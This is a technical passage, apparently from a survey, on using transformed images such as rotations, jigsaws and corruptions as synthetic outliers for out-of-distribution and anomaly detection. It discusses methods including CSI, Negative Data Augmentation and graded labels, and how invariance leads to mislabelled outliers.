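Bergman and Hoshen also extended the method to data in tables, where a quarter turn has no meaning. They multiply the list of values by a random matrix and add a random vector. Unlike the affine maps that move pixels around a frame, this one would mix all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image. Random matrices did poorly on CIFAR-10 because image networks depend on neighbouring pixels being related, but the order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary. The number of possible random maps is also unlimited, and an attacker who doesn't know which ones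 the detector uses should find it harder to disguise an outlier.

### Rotation prediction with and without class labels

In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) split the task of identifying the transformation into three parts. Their one-class network has separate outputs for predicting the rotation, the vertical shift and the horizontal shift. The program transforms each image with all 36 combinations of four rotations, three vertical shifts and three horizontal shifts, then adds up the probabilities the network assigns to the correct answers. Images with a low total are treated as unusual.

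A network trained to predict rotations and shifts had a mean AUROC of 90.1% on one-class CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure, with real photographs from the web as outliers, reached 87.3%, and the two methods combined reached 95.6%. The combined method applied the same rotations and shifts to the outliers, so that the network couldn't distinguish them by the processing alone. The gap between the separate methods was wider on 30 classes of ImageNet, where outlier exposure reached only 56.1%. Predicting rotations alone reached 65.3%, and adding shifts raised this to 77.9%. Adding an attention mechanism and the task of recognising whether an image had been resized raised it to 85.7%.

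The method also works alongside an ordinary classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues added an output that predicts the rotation to a CIFAR-10 classifier, then combined the classifier's usual score with the rotation loss. Average AUROC over eight kinds of OOD image rose from 91.4% to 96.2%. They argue that predicting rotation forces the network to learn shapes, because stripes may be enough to identify a zebra but not to tell which way up it is. The improvement was much smaller on photographs that closely resembled the training data. Against CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 87.2% to 90.9%, but catching 95% of the outliers still caused false alarms on 44.9% of ID images, down from 45.9%.

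### Negative Data Augmentation

In all these methods, an upside-down dog is just another labeled image. In Negative Data Augmentation, Sinha and colleagues make the stronger assumption that developers can generate images from a distribution q whose support does not overlap that of the training distribution p.

Sinha and colleagues expect such images to exist because of the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding pixel space. Almost any large enough disturbance would then move an image off the surface. Random noise is also off the surface, but it reveals little about where the surface lies. They want outliers close to the surface, so they prefer operations that preserve small details but break the overall layout, such as jigsaw and stitching.

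They mainly use these outliers to train a generative adversarial network, which consists of two competing networks. A generator G makes images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Normally the discriminator learns to accept training images and reject the generator's output. Sinha and colleagues give it transformed images to reject as well:

min over G, max over D: E_p[log D(x)] + E_m[log(1 − D(x))], where m = λG + (1−λ)q.

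E_p is the average over training images and E_m the average over the mixture m, in which a share λ comes from the generator and the rest from q. For CIFAR-10, λ is 0.25, so three-quarters of the images to reject are transformed ones. The best discriminator is

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + λG(x) + (1−λ)q(x)).

This is the formula for the best ID-against-outlier classifier with equal weights, and the mixture serves as the reference distribution.

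Sinha and colleagues prove that the extra outliers do not change the best generator if the supports of p and q are disjoint. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, the best generator still reproduces p exactly. With limited data, the outliers can help by training the generator not to make images like them.

If the supports overlap, the best generator can change. Suppose 80% of the dogs in the training photographs face left, so only 20% do in the mirrored copies. The generator is trained to make the whole mixture resemble the training photographs. With λ = 0.25, at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40% of the dogs in the mixture can face left, which is still below 80%. The best generator therefore produces only left-facing dogs, although 20% of the dogs in the training photographs face right.

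Sinha and colleagues tested each transformation on CIFAR-10 as a source of both outliers and ordinary extra training images. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. A lower FID is better. Without any transformation, the FID was 18.64.

| Transformation | FID with transformed images as extra training data | FID with transformed images as outliers |
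|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 98.09 | 12.61 |
| Stitching | 108.69 | 13.97 |
| Cutout | 79.72 | 14.69 |
| Random crop | 20.02 | 15.05 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.41 | 18.72 |
| Horizontal flip | 16.65 | 124.32 |

The jigsaw and noise results fit the theory, since broken layouts make useful outliers and noise changes almost nothing. Using flipped images as outliers did great damage, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to overlap, since a mirrored photograph is usually as plausible as the original. Overlap may not fully explain the damage. If mirroring left the distribution exactly unchanged, the best generator would still reproduce p, because mixing p with itself has no effect. Training probably also suffered because the discriminator could not distinguish most of its "fake" images from real ones. Random crops don't fit the theory neatly either, since they improved the generator when used as outliers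 even though many of them are plausible photographs.

The effect on OOD detection was modest. With the discriminator's output as the score, jigsaw outliers raised the average AUROC on five OOD datasets from 57% to 63%. AUROC rose from 35% to 58% on photographs of places but fell from 75% to 61% on house numbers. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier does much better than either version.

### How CSI works

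Sinha and colleagues also added jigsaw images to contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing images. *CSI* ("contrasting shifted instances"), a 2020 paper by Tack, Mo and colleagues, had already based an OOD detector on a similar idea. Its method builds on SimCLR, a contrastive learning method.

SimCLR makes two altered copies of every image in a batch, using changes that should be harmless: cropping, flipping, colour changes and conversion to grey. The network turns each copy a into a feature vector z(a). Training pulls the two copies of an image together and pushes copies of different images apart. The loss for a copy a with partner b is

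−log [ e^(sim(a, b)/τ) / Σ_c e^(sim(a, c)/τ) ],

where c runs over every other copy in the batch, sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.5 and there are only two copies besides a and b, each with a similarity of 0.1 to a. If the partner's similarity is 0.5, the loss is 0.64. Raising it to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.34.

CSI changes the training in two ways:

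1. Before SimCLR makes its copies, a program turns every image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. SimCLR then treats the four versions as four different images. A batch of 32 photographs becomes 128 images and 256 copies. An upright copy of a dog has one partner to move towards and 254 copies to move away from, six of which show the same dog turned.
2. An extra output learns to name the turn, as in the earlier methods. CSI adds this classification loss to the contrastive loss with equal weight.

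CSI therefore combines both uses of a transformation. Its score also has two parts. The contrastive part starts from the similarity between a new image x and the closest training image x_m, multiplied by the length of the new image's feature vector:

s(x) = max_m sim(z(x_m), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

The length helps because the network tends to produce longer vectors for ID images. A dog with a similarity of 0.9 and a length of 20 scores 18, while a bicycle with a similarity of 0.7 and a length of 12 scores 8.4. The detector repeats this for all four turns, comparing the turned image with training images turned the same way, and divides each result by the average for the training images. The classification part sums the logits for the correct turns, with similar scaling. The detector adds the two parts and averages the total over several random copies of the image.

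### What CSI achieved

On one-class CIFAR-10, CSI had a mean AUROC of 94.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported 90.1% for the best earlier method, using a different network. When Tack and colleagues reran that method on their own network, it reached 89.8%, so the improvement was not due to the network. Bergman and Hoshen's detector fell from 88.2% to 85.1% in the same rerun, which suggests that differences of two or three points between papers may mean little. CSI led by more on harder data, scoring 89.6% against 79.8% on the CIFAR-100 superclasses and 91.6% against 85.7% on 30 ImageNet classes.

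Both changes to the training helped. SimCLR alone had a mean AUROC of 87.9% on one-class CIFAR-10. Contrasting images with their rotated copies raised it to 91.6%, training the network to predict the rotation without any contrastive loss gave 88.6%, and the full method, CSI, gave 94.3%. Much of CSI's performance therefore comes from contrastive learning itself, since SimCLR alone nearly matched the methods that predict the rotation.

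Tack and colleagues also trained CSI on all of CIFAR-10 without labels. Its AUROC was 99.8% against house numbers and 89.2% against CIFAR-100. Against blends of two CIFAR-10 images it was 79.3%, compared with 68.1% for the best naming method. They also found that incorrect resizing had left traces in the images of two popular OOD datasets, making them easy to detect. On corrected versions, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3% for one dataset and from 97.6% to 93.3% for the other. The best naming method's AUROC fell from 92.8% to 81.6% and from 94.2% to 86.7%.

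When class labels are available, CSI treats each pair of class and turn as a separate label. CIFAR-10 then has 40 labels, such as "dog, upright" and "dog, upside down". The final classifier averages its predictions over the four turns, which makes it four times slower. Its accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 93.0% for ordinary training, and AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 85.8% to 92.2%. In contrast, accuracy fell when Techapanurak and colleagues used corrupted images as outliers. One likely reason is that their classifier was trained to give uncertain predictions on corrupted images, whereas CSI is still trained to classify an upside-down dog as a dog.

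### Choosing a transformation by its "OOD-ness"

A contrastive method can use a transformation in two opposite ways. If a developer adds rotation to the harmless changes, the network learns to give an upright dog and a sideways dog similar features, but if the developer treats rotation as a shift, it learns to separate them. Tack and colleagues tried six transformations both ways on one-class CIFAR-10, where plain SimCLR scores 87.9%.

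They also wanted to predict which transformations would make good outliers, so they trained plain SimCLR on the in-distribution images and measured how well its score separated unaltered images from transformed ones. They call the resulting AUROC the transformation's "OOD-ness". At 50%, the score separates the two no better than chance.

| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC when treated as harmless | AUROC when treated as a shift |
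|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Jigsaw | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Cutout | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Sobel filter (keeps only edges) | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

Training the network to treat rotated images the same as the originals lowered the AUROC to 76.5%, while training it to distinguish them raised the AUROC to 94.3%. Rotation and jigsaw had the highest OOD-ness and also gave the best results when the network was trained to distinguish transformed images from the originals. OOD-ness was a poor guide to AUROC among the other four transformations, where cutout had the highest OOD-ness but only the third-highest AUROC.

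OOD-ness is in effect another working definition of "outside", because it depends on how unusual a transformed image is by one particular detector's measure, not on how closely it resembles real outliers. Pure noise might well have an OOD-ness near 100%, though a detector learns very little from it. Tack and colleagues therefore also require the transformed image to stay meaningful, but OOD-ness doesn't test this, so the developer has to judge it.

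The measure was most useful on textures, many of which have no right way up. Tack and colleagues trained CSI on texture photographs and used pictures of textiles as outliers. Rotation had an OOD-ness of 50.6%, and using it as a shift lowered AUROC from 70.3% to 65.9%. Gaussian noise had an OOD-ness of 75.7% and raised AUROC to 80.1%. A developer could have predicted both results from the ID images alone, but one pair of datasets is limited evidence for a general rule.

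Reviewers of CSI raised related doubts in comments that NeurIPS (2020) published. One thought rotation might work for carefully selected datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but did not expect it to be enough for real data. Another asked whether there was a principled way to choose the set of transformations, since the experiments mostly tested them one at a time. A third thought the paper did not clearly explain why the transformations help.

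### Letting a program choose the transformations

Mohseni and colleagues set out to automate the choice. For each of their seven candidate transformations, the network has an output that names the version applied, such as the angle of rotation. If class labels are available, it also has an output that names the class of the transformed image. The total loss is

L_total = L_main + (1/N) Σ_n (λ_n · L_n + λ′_n · L′_n),

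where L_main is the ordinary classification loss, N is the number of transformations, L_n is the loss for naming the version of transformation n, and L′_n is the loss for naming the class. The weights λ_n and λ′_n determine how much each task counts.

The program first searches for the best subset of the seven transformations, training a classifier for each subset it tries. It then adjusts the weights during training. In both steps it tries to reduce the classification loss on held-out ID images, so it needs no outliers. It also never checks whether the transformed images are outside the training distribution. Mohseni and colleagues assume that transformations that help the network classify ID images will also help with OOD detection.

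The assumption held up fairly well in a test with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. With all seven transformations at equal weight, AUROC was 90.4%. Adjusting the weights raised it to 91.7%, choosing the subset to 92.9%, and doing both to 93.1%. Letting the program use real outliers to guide its choices raised AUROC only to 93.2%.

The best transformations varied with the data. Rotation was the most effective on CIFAR-10 but among the least effective on CIFAR-100, where sharpening and colour changes did better. Both datasets contain small, mostly upright photographs of everyday things, so a developer judging by eye would probably have expected rotation to work equally well on both. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, the ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 78.3%, rotation prediction 74.7% and CSI 76.0%. Averaging CSI's predictions over the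 rotations raised its AUROC to 78.4%, only 0.1 percentage points better than using no transformation.

Averaged over six OOD datasets, the automatic method scored 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 95.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.0% and 94.4% for the averaged version of CSI. CSI scored higher on one-class CIFAR-10, with 94.3% against 90.9%, though Mohseni and colleagues note that its score takes far more computation.

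### Pretrained networks

All the detectors above learn from the ID images alone, unless they use outlier exposure. A one-class CIFAR-10 detector must therefore learn what matters in an image from 5,000 small photographs. A network pretrained on a large general collection of images already has useful features. *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* (Reiss and Hoshen, 2021) reports earlier findings that simply measuring the distance to the nearest training images in such a network's features beats nearly all the methods that train from scratch.

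Reiss and Hoshen tried to improve the pretrained features by contrastive training on the normal images, but the features quickly got worse. They attribute this to how the training changes the directions of the feature vectors. If the normal images are all dogs, for example, a network pretrained on 1,000 kinds of object gives them feature vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Contrastive training pushes the vectors of different images apart and spreads the dogs over all directions, including those where outliers would otherwise stand out.

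They solve this by subtracting the average feature vector of the training images before comparing directions. Suppose two dogs have the features (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1), and the average is (0.995, 0). Subtracting the average changes their cosine similarity from 0.98 to −1, which means they point in opposite directions. Because the two dogs are already far apart by this measure, training can mainly pull copies of the same image together. The resulting detector had a mean AUROC of 98.6% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 94.3% for CSI.

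The comparison is somewhat unfair to CSI, because the pretrained network had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, which include dogs, frogs and trucks. When dogs are the normal class in CIFAR-10, frogs and trucks are outliers that the network has already been trained to recognise, even though nobody labelled them as outliers. Reiss and Hoshen reply that pretrained features also work on data very different from ImageNet, including aerial and medical images. The extra training is an advantage anyway for a developer who only wants the best detector.

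### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

CSI still appears in comparisons of detectors trained on CIFAR, but it no longer scores highest. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that, for a CIFAR-10 classifier, CSI has an average AUROC of 89.5% on near-OOD datasets and 92.0% on far-OOD ones. The plain confidence baseline reaches 88.0% and 90.7%, so CSI's extra training gains less than two points. A newer method, CRAFT, scores 91.1% and 93.9%.

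*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a larger gap on its CIFAR-10 tests, where CSI averages 91.4% and SSD+, a detector that measures distances between features, averages 96.8%. Mohseni and colleagues had found the opposite order, with 92.5% for SSD+ and 93.2% for CSI even without averaging over the turns. The two comparisons used different sets of OOD images. The choice of network may matter too, since the 2025 paper gives CSI 96.1% in a comparison that used a wider network.

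Much of the recent work on pretrained models concerns factory inspection, where the outliers are defects. Methods that train a network to identify which transformation was applied to an image had never done well there. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), a survey, notes that these methods improved results on CIFAR-10 but perform poorly on MVTec AD, a standard set of photographs of industrial products and materials. This is probably because a small scratch on a metal part doesn't make it harder to tell which way up the part is.

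Pretrained networks suit this task better, even with very few normal images. *Search is All You Need for Few-shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports AUROCs on MVTec AD from 86.9% to 95.0%, depending on the pretrained network. Results can also vary by product. With a single normal image, the detector in *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) scores 99.3% on capsules but 64.9% on one type of macaroni. Some developers use the pretrained network without further training. *Semantic-Deviation-Anchored Multi-Branch Fusion for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2026) does so with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, to find anomalies on coal conveyor belts.

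Larger models have not solved the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Layer Visual Representations of Large Vision-Language Models for Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests features from models that handle both images and text. The best features reach an AUROC of 94.0% on MVTec AD but only 71.4% on MVTec LOCO AD, a related dataset that includes logical errors such as a missing or misplaced part.

None of these industrial results can be compared directly with CSI's 94.3% on CIFAR-10, because the images and outliers differ too much. The clearest comparison is still on one-class CIFAR-10, where pretrained features scored more than four points higher. Training from scratch on transformed images makes most sense when no pretrained network suits the data, or when a developer wants a detector that has learned only from the training set.

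## When a transformed image still belongs to the training distribution

A photograph of sand turned upside down is another ordinary photograph of sand. If a developer uses it as a synthetic outlier, the detector learns to reject images it should accept. A synthetic outlier is mislabelled if it could have come from the training distribution p. The number of mislabelled outliers a transformation produces depends on both the transformation and the training images.

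### Invariance

A distribution is invariant under a transformation if transforming every image leaves the distribution unchanged. For a quarter turn, this means p(x) = p(x₉₀) for every image x, so the turned image is as likely as the original. Turned images used as outliers then follow the same distribution as the training images, and the detector can't learn anything from them. Textures often come close to this invariance, as do many aerial and microscope images. *Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a rotationally symmetric model* (2022) gives medical diagnosis as an example of a field where rotation by any angle doesn't matter. That is true of microscope images of tissue but not of chest X-rays, which have a clear top and bottom.

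Rotated images may work well as outliers on standard benchmarks only because people rarely photograph animals or cars upside down. Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, and give as a counterexample photographs of spacecraft, which appear at many angles. They add that a developer can't be sure a transformed image is a real anomaly without prior knowledge of both the normal and the abnormal data.

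Classes in the same dataset can also differ in whether a rotated image still belongs to the distribution. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues point out in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) that baseballs appear in photographs at any angle, while coffee mugs usually have the handle at the side. Of the 15 kinds of product and material in MVTec AD, only hazelnuts and screws lie at arbitrary angles in the normal images, according to *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025).

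Invariance also defeats detectors that predict which transformation was applied to an image, such as Golan and El-Yaniv's. Park, Jung and Teoh (2020), in *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection*, prove that these detectors fail if turning or shifting a normal image always gives another normal image. The network can't distinguish the transformations, so it assigns the same probability to all of them. Every normal image then gets the highest possible novelty score, so no outlier can score higher and the AUROC is at most 50%.

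The proof also requires the transformed images to be equally likely, a condition Park and colleagues do not state. If upside-down photographs occur but are rare, a good network can still predict the rotation almost every time.

Invariance is only one reason these methods fail. CSI, the contrastive detector that lost accuracy on textures when it treated rotation as a shift, also does poorly on MVTec AD. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, report an AUROC of 51.7% for CSI on screws, which is consistent with invariance being the cause. But CSI reaches 66.7% on hazelnuts, which also lie at any angle, and that is above its average of 63.8% over all 15 categories. The small size of the defects probably matters more than invariance here.

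### Images that turn into other images, and changes too weak to matter

A transformation can also turn one kind of training image into another. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so it is still an ordinary image even though its label has changed. *LieAugmenter* (2025) notes that rotating digits can make 6s and 9s harder to tell apart. Similarly, mirroring a photograph of a dog facing left produces one of a dog facing right.

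However, mirrored photographs rarely follow exactly the same distribution as the originals. In *Visual Chirality* (2020), networks could recognise mirrored photographs from clues such as text, watches and which side of a shirt the buttons are on. A mirrored street scene with a shop sign could therefore be a valid outlier, but a mirrored photograph of a cat on a lawn probably couldn't.

A transformation may also be too weak to move an image outside the training distribution. People often hold a camera slightly off level, so a holiday photograph rotated by 2° could easily have come from the same source as the training images. The developer can use a stronger rotation, such as 45°. This doesn't help with a photograph of sand, because at any angle it still looks like an ordinary photograph of sand.

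### Measuring how far a dataset is from invariance

Lawrence and colleagues measure invariance by training a network to tell original images from transformed ones. They leave half of a dataset unchanged and rotate each image in the other half by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, chosen at random. The network's accuracy on new images shows how different the two halves are. If the distribution is invariant, no network can do better than 50%.

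The maximum is 87.5%, because a quarter of the "turned" images have a turn of 0° and look like originals. In general, suppose that m of an image's r versions are equally likely in the original data and that the others never occur. The best possible accuracy is then

1 − m/(2r).

With four turns, this gives 87.5% if only the upright version occurs, 75% if two versions do and 50% if all four do.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy was between 86.9% and 87.5%, close to the maximum. The other datasets, mostly of molecules and three-dimensional shapes, also had strongly preferred orientations. For ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of objects such as furniture, accuracy was 96.6% on whole objects of 1,024 points but only 55.6% on small pieces of ten points. A small piece of a chair leg has no obvious top, although the chair does. If the same holds for photographs,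 a detector that relies on small areas may be poor at distinguishing rotated outliers, even when a person can see at once that the picture is upside down.

### Half-turned digits

Suppose a developer trains a detector on images of the ten digits, all equally common, and adds one half-turned copy of each image as an outlier. In an idealised version of this dataset, 0, 1 and 8 look the same after a half turn, 6 and 9 swap, and the other five become shapes that nobody writes. (On a digital clock, 2 and 5 would also look the same.)

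With equal numbers of ID images and outliers, the best classifier's score for an image is p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)):

- For an 8, the turned copies are exactly as common as the originals. So q(x) = p(x), and the score is 1/2.
- For a 6, the outliers that look the same come from turned 9s. These are as common as genuine 6s, so the score is again 1/2.
- For a 7, no turned digit looks the same. So q(x) is close to zero, and the score is close to 1.

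Genuine images of 0, 1, 6, 8 and 9 therefore score 1/2, and those of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 score nearly 1. The best classifier labels 75% of the training examples correctly, because it gets nearly all of one half right and can only guess on the other. More data or a larger network wouldn't raise that accuracy.

The effect on detection can be serious. To accept 95% of genuine digits, the developer must set the threshold no higher than 1/2. Suppose the detector is tested on letters of the alphabet, which were not in its training data, and gives each one a score of 0.6. It accepts all of them and ranks them as more normal than half of the genuine digits, so its AUROC is 50%.

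Outlier exposure has a similar effect on confidence. With the usual weight of λ = 0.5, the best classifier gives a perfectly clear 8 a confidence of 2/3 + 1/30, or 70%, and a clear 7 nearly 100%. It still classifies the 8 correctly, because the loss lowers the probability of "8" without raising any other digit's probability above it.

Real handwriting is less symmetrical than this. In the test used by Lawrence and colleagues, the idealised digits would limit accuracy to 81.25%, the average of 75% for the five affected digits and 87.5% for the others. The measured accuracy was about six points higher, so a network can usually distinguish a turned 8 from a genuine one, perhaps because people often make the upper loop smaller. If density defines the training distribution, most turned 8s are therefore outside it. But they are still 8s to a program that reads digits, and rejecting them might be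 a mistake.

### What a small share of mislabelled outliers does

Let ε be the share of outliers that are mislabelled, again with equal numbers of ID images and outliers. If these mistakes are spread evenly over the ID images, and the remaining outliers are outside the support of p, then q(x) = εp(x) at every ID image. The best classifier's score for an ID image is

c*(x) = 1 / (1 + ε).

ID images score 0.99 if 1% of the outliers are mislabelled, 0.91 if 10% are, and 0.67 if 50% are. Outliers that really are outside the distribution score zero, so the best classifier still separates them perfectly from ID images. Evenly spread mistakes therefore do little harm in theory, as long as the developer sets the threshold from the scores of ID images instead of using 0.5.

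The mistakes do more damage when they are concentrated in a few kinds of image. If they are spread evenly over a share s of the ID images, the score for those images becomes 1/(1 + ε/s). In the digit example, ε and s are both 50%, so the score is 1/2. If 1% of the training photographs show oranges and rotation leaves only the oranges unchanged, rotating every photograph gives ε = 1% and s = 1%. Every genuine orange then also scores 1/2, even though 99% of the outliers are correct.

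The usual measures can hide this problem. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images may reject the other 5%, so it could reject every orange with little change in its TNR. A developer would notice only by checking the rejection rate for each class. If the affected class made up 10% of the data, the threshold would have to fall to 1/2 or below, and the problem would be easier to see.

Treating transformed images as outliers is a mistake more often for some classes than for others, which may explain some results with photographs. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) used rotated CIFAR-10 images as outliers and found that detection was worse for some classes, especially planes and cars. It attributes this to overlap between the rotated images and the originals. The problem disappeared when the outliers came from another dataset. Overlap is plausible for planes, which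 often appear at an angle against the sky, but less so for cars. Images from another dataset are also more varied than rotated copies, which could explain part of the improvement.

Correcting the labels gives more direct evidence. In the street scenes made by Ilyas and colleagues, a check found 1,307 cars that the image generator had replaced with other cars. Restoring their car labels raised average precision for cars, which reflects both missed cars and false alarms, from 51.0% to 54.7%.

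### Corrupted photographs and graded labels

Whether a rotated image still belongs to the training distribution often depends on whether its class has a right way up. For fog or blur, it usually depends on whether the image has changed so much that nobody can recognise it. Techapanurak and colleagues applied 15 corruptions at five strengths to CIFAR-100, giving 75 versions of every image. Their classifier lost accuracy when it treated the corrupted images as outliers. They also tried treating them all as in-distribution. The table compares both treatments with the graded labels they eventually used.

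| Treatment of corrupted images | Accuracy on clean images | TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 79.2% | 23.4% |
| All ID, with their original labels | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| All OOD | 76.6% | 85.1% |
| Graded labels | 79.2% | 86.0% |

Neither the ID nor the OOD label suits all 75 versions. If the corrupted images all count as ID, the network has to classify objects that severe corruption may have made unrecognisable, and accuracy falls by 6.7 points. If they all count as OOD, it has to give uncertain predictions even for images with barely visible fog, and accuracy falls by 2.6 points.

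Mislabelling alone shouldn't cause that second drop. In theory, outlier exposure lowers the probability of the correct class but leaves it the most likely, as with the clear 8. The loss of accuracy must therefore be related to how a real network learns from limited data. For example, it may be hard for the network to be confident about a clean image and unsure about an almost identical one.

Graded labels avoid having to choose between ID and OOD. The method has four steps:

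1. Train a classifier on clean images only.
2. Apply each of the 75 corruptions to the whole training set and measure the classifier's accuracy on the result.
3. Use that accuracy as the target probability of the correct class, and divide the remainder equally among the other classes.
4. Train a new network from scratch on clean images with ordinary labels and corrupted images with graded ones.

For corruption i, with accuracy acc_i and K classes, the target is

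t_j = acc_i for the correct class, and (1 − acc_i)/(K − 1) for every other class.

Suppose the clean classifier recognises 40% of images in moderate fog. The target for a dog in that fog is then 40% "dog" and about 0.6% for each of the other 99 classes. If a corruption reduces accuracy to 1%, the same as guessing among 100 classes, the target is 1% for every class, which is also the target that outlier exposure uses for outliers. During training, the program corrupts one image in five and chooses corruptions so that the target probabilities are spread as evenly as possible between 1% and 100%. The detector flags images whose predicted probabilities have high entropy, meaning they are spread over many classes.

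Grading mostly improves accuracy, which returns to 79.2%. The TNR of 86.0% is only slightly higher than when all the corrupted images counted as outliers, and it comes from a later experiment in which a network trained on clean images had a TNR of 25.2%. The earlier experiment also used equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, and corrupting fewer images might itself protect accuracy. However, Techapanurak and colleagues report that results changed little when the share of corrupted images varied between zero and a half. Grading also reduced the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 10.7 to 4.8 percentage points.

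Much of the improvement in detection came from elastic warping, which alone gave a TNR of 77.9%. JPEG compression gave 63.0%, and none of the other 13 corruptions gave more than 39.2%. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with black or white, gave 25.9%.

Graded labels also had one clear failure that can't be seen in the average, lowering the TNR from 22.4% to 14.4% when the outliers were CIFAR-10 images. These are clear photographs of unfamiliar objects, and training a network to give less confident predictions on damaged images doesn't necessarily make it less confident on clear ones.

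### Checking an outlier with another detector

A program that could reliably find and discard transformed images that are still ID would prevent mislabelled outliers, but it would already be an OOD detector. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, saying that their filter needs a model that accurately captures the normal data.

The filter uses a weaker detector. A network learns to name transformations such as jigsaw, rotation and heavy blurring, and a mixture of Gaussians is then fitted to the features it gives the normal images. When a program transforms an image to make an outlier, the filter checks how likely the new image's features are under this mixture. It accepts the image only if they are less likely than those of about 95% of normal images. Otherwise the program tries another random combination of transformations.

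The filter is not a very good detector on its own. Its AUROC ranges from 64.9% on VisA, a set of industrial photographs, to 86.0% on MNIST, with 77.1% on CIFAR-10. Yet it seems to help the final detector, whose average AUROC over ten datasets fell from 84.9% to 78.9% when the filter was removed. Results got worse on eight of the ten, including MVTec AD, where AUROC fell from 89.1% to 76.0%, and improved on MNIST and VisA.

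Mirzaei and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of false anomalies. But stronger transformations are also more likely to pass the filter, so the final detector might have benefited from more extreme outliers even if none of the discarded images were mislabelled. A test that matched transformation strength with and without the filter could separate the two explanations.

The filter can also fail completely if the data are invariant under all the transformations it uses. Every transformed image is then an ordinary one, but the filter's threshold is defined so that about 5% of ordinary images fall below it. The program keeps trying transformations until an image does, which takes about 20 attempts on average. Every outlier it produces is therefore a mislabelled normal image from the 5% that the filter scores as least likely. The new detector learns to reject those images, so it copies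 the old one. Jigsaws and heavy blurring make this unlikely with ordinary photographs, but the risk is greater if a developer uses only rotations.

A preliminary detector can also miss the features that matter. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail if a network's features contain no information about the labels that separate ID from OOD images. For example, a network trained to predict rotation might learn to find the sky and ignore the vehicle. A filter built on its features could reject a sideways car because the sky is in the wrong place, but it couldn't detect that an elastic warp had made the car unrecognisable.

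*Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2024) chooses transformations for the whole dataset instead of checking each image. It estimates how far each transformation moves the density of the training images and more often uses the ones that move it furthest. Its example is that a bottle may still look normal after rotation but a car may not. This approach should produce fewer mislabelled outliers, but it still depends on a good density estimate and, like CSI's OOD-ness measure, could favour images too strange to be useful.

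### Comparing originals with transformed copies

Lawrence and colleagues' invariance test can also check single images. It requires no real outliers, because the developer already has the originals and the transformed copies. With four possible rotations, the best network assigns an original image a 1/2 probability of being unaltered if all four versions are equally common, and 4/5 if only one version ever occurs. It assigns a probability of zero to a version that never occurs.

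They use a threshold of 0.45 to decide which rotated images to add to a classifier's training data as in-distribution images. They tested this on 1,000 digits from each of three versions of MNIST, with no digits rotated, all digits rotated, or only 3, 4 and 5 rotated. In each case, the classifier did about as well as it did with the better of two fixed policies, adding every rotation or adding none. A developer could instead use the threshold to choose outliers, keeping only the images that fall below it. In the digit example, this would remove the rotated 0s, 1s, 6s, 8s and 9s and raise the score of a genuine 8 from 1/2 to nearly 1.

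However, the checking network is itself an ID-against-outlier detector and has the same weaknesses. If it is too simple, the data can appear invariant to a transformation when they aren't. Lawrence and colleagues show this with points on two interleaved spirals, one placed above the other. Moving a point to the other spiral's level always takes it outside the data distribution. To detect this, the network has to identify which spiral the point belongs to, and a small network scored only 50%.

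The opposite error is also possible. *Visual Chirality* shows that JPEG compression and the processing of a camera's raw colour data can leave traces that reveal whether an image has been mirrored. If the checking network relied on these traces, the developer would wrongly conclude that mirroring makes good outliers.

### Where classifier accuracy misleads

Graded labels depend on another proxy, the accuracy of a classifier trained on clean images. This accuracy is easy to measure, requires no anomalies, and often agrees with common sense. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) rotated ImageNet photographs by 90° and found that accuracy fell by 55% for vehicles and 50% for buildings, but by 4% for invertebrates, which the training photographs showed at many angles.

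But a classifier can recognise an image that the training source would almost never produce. In the same study, the classifier could still identify zebras and some other classes after a quarter turn, apparently using the stripes in the zebras' case. A sideways zebra would therefore be in-distribution if judged by accuracy. A developer who defines "outside" by density would still count it as a valid outlier, but one who only cares whether the label still applies would not.

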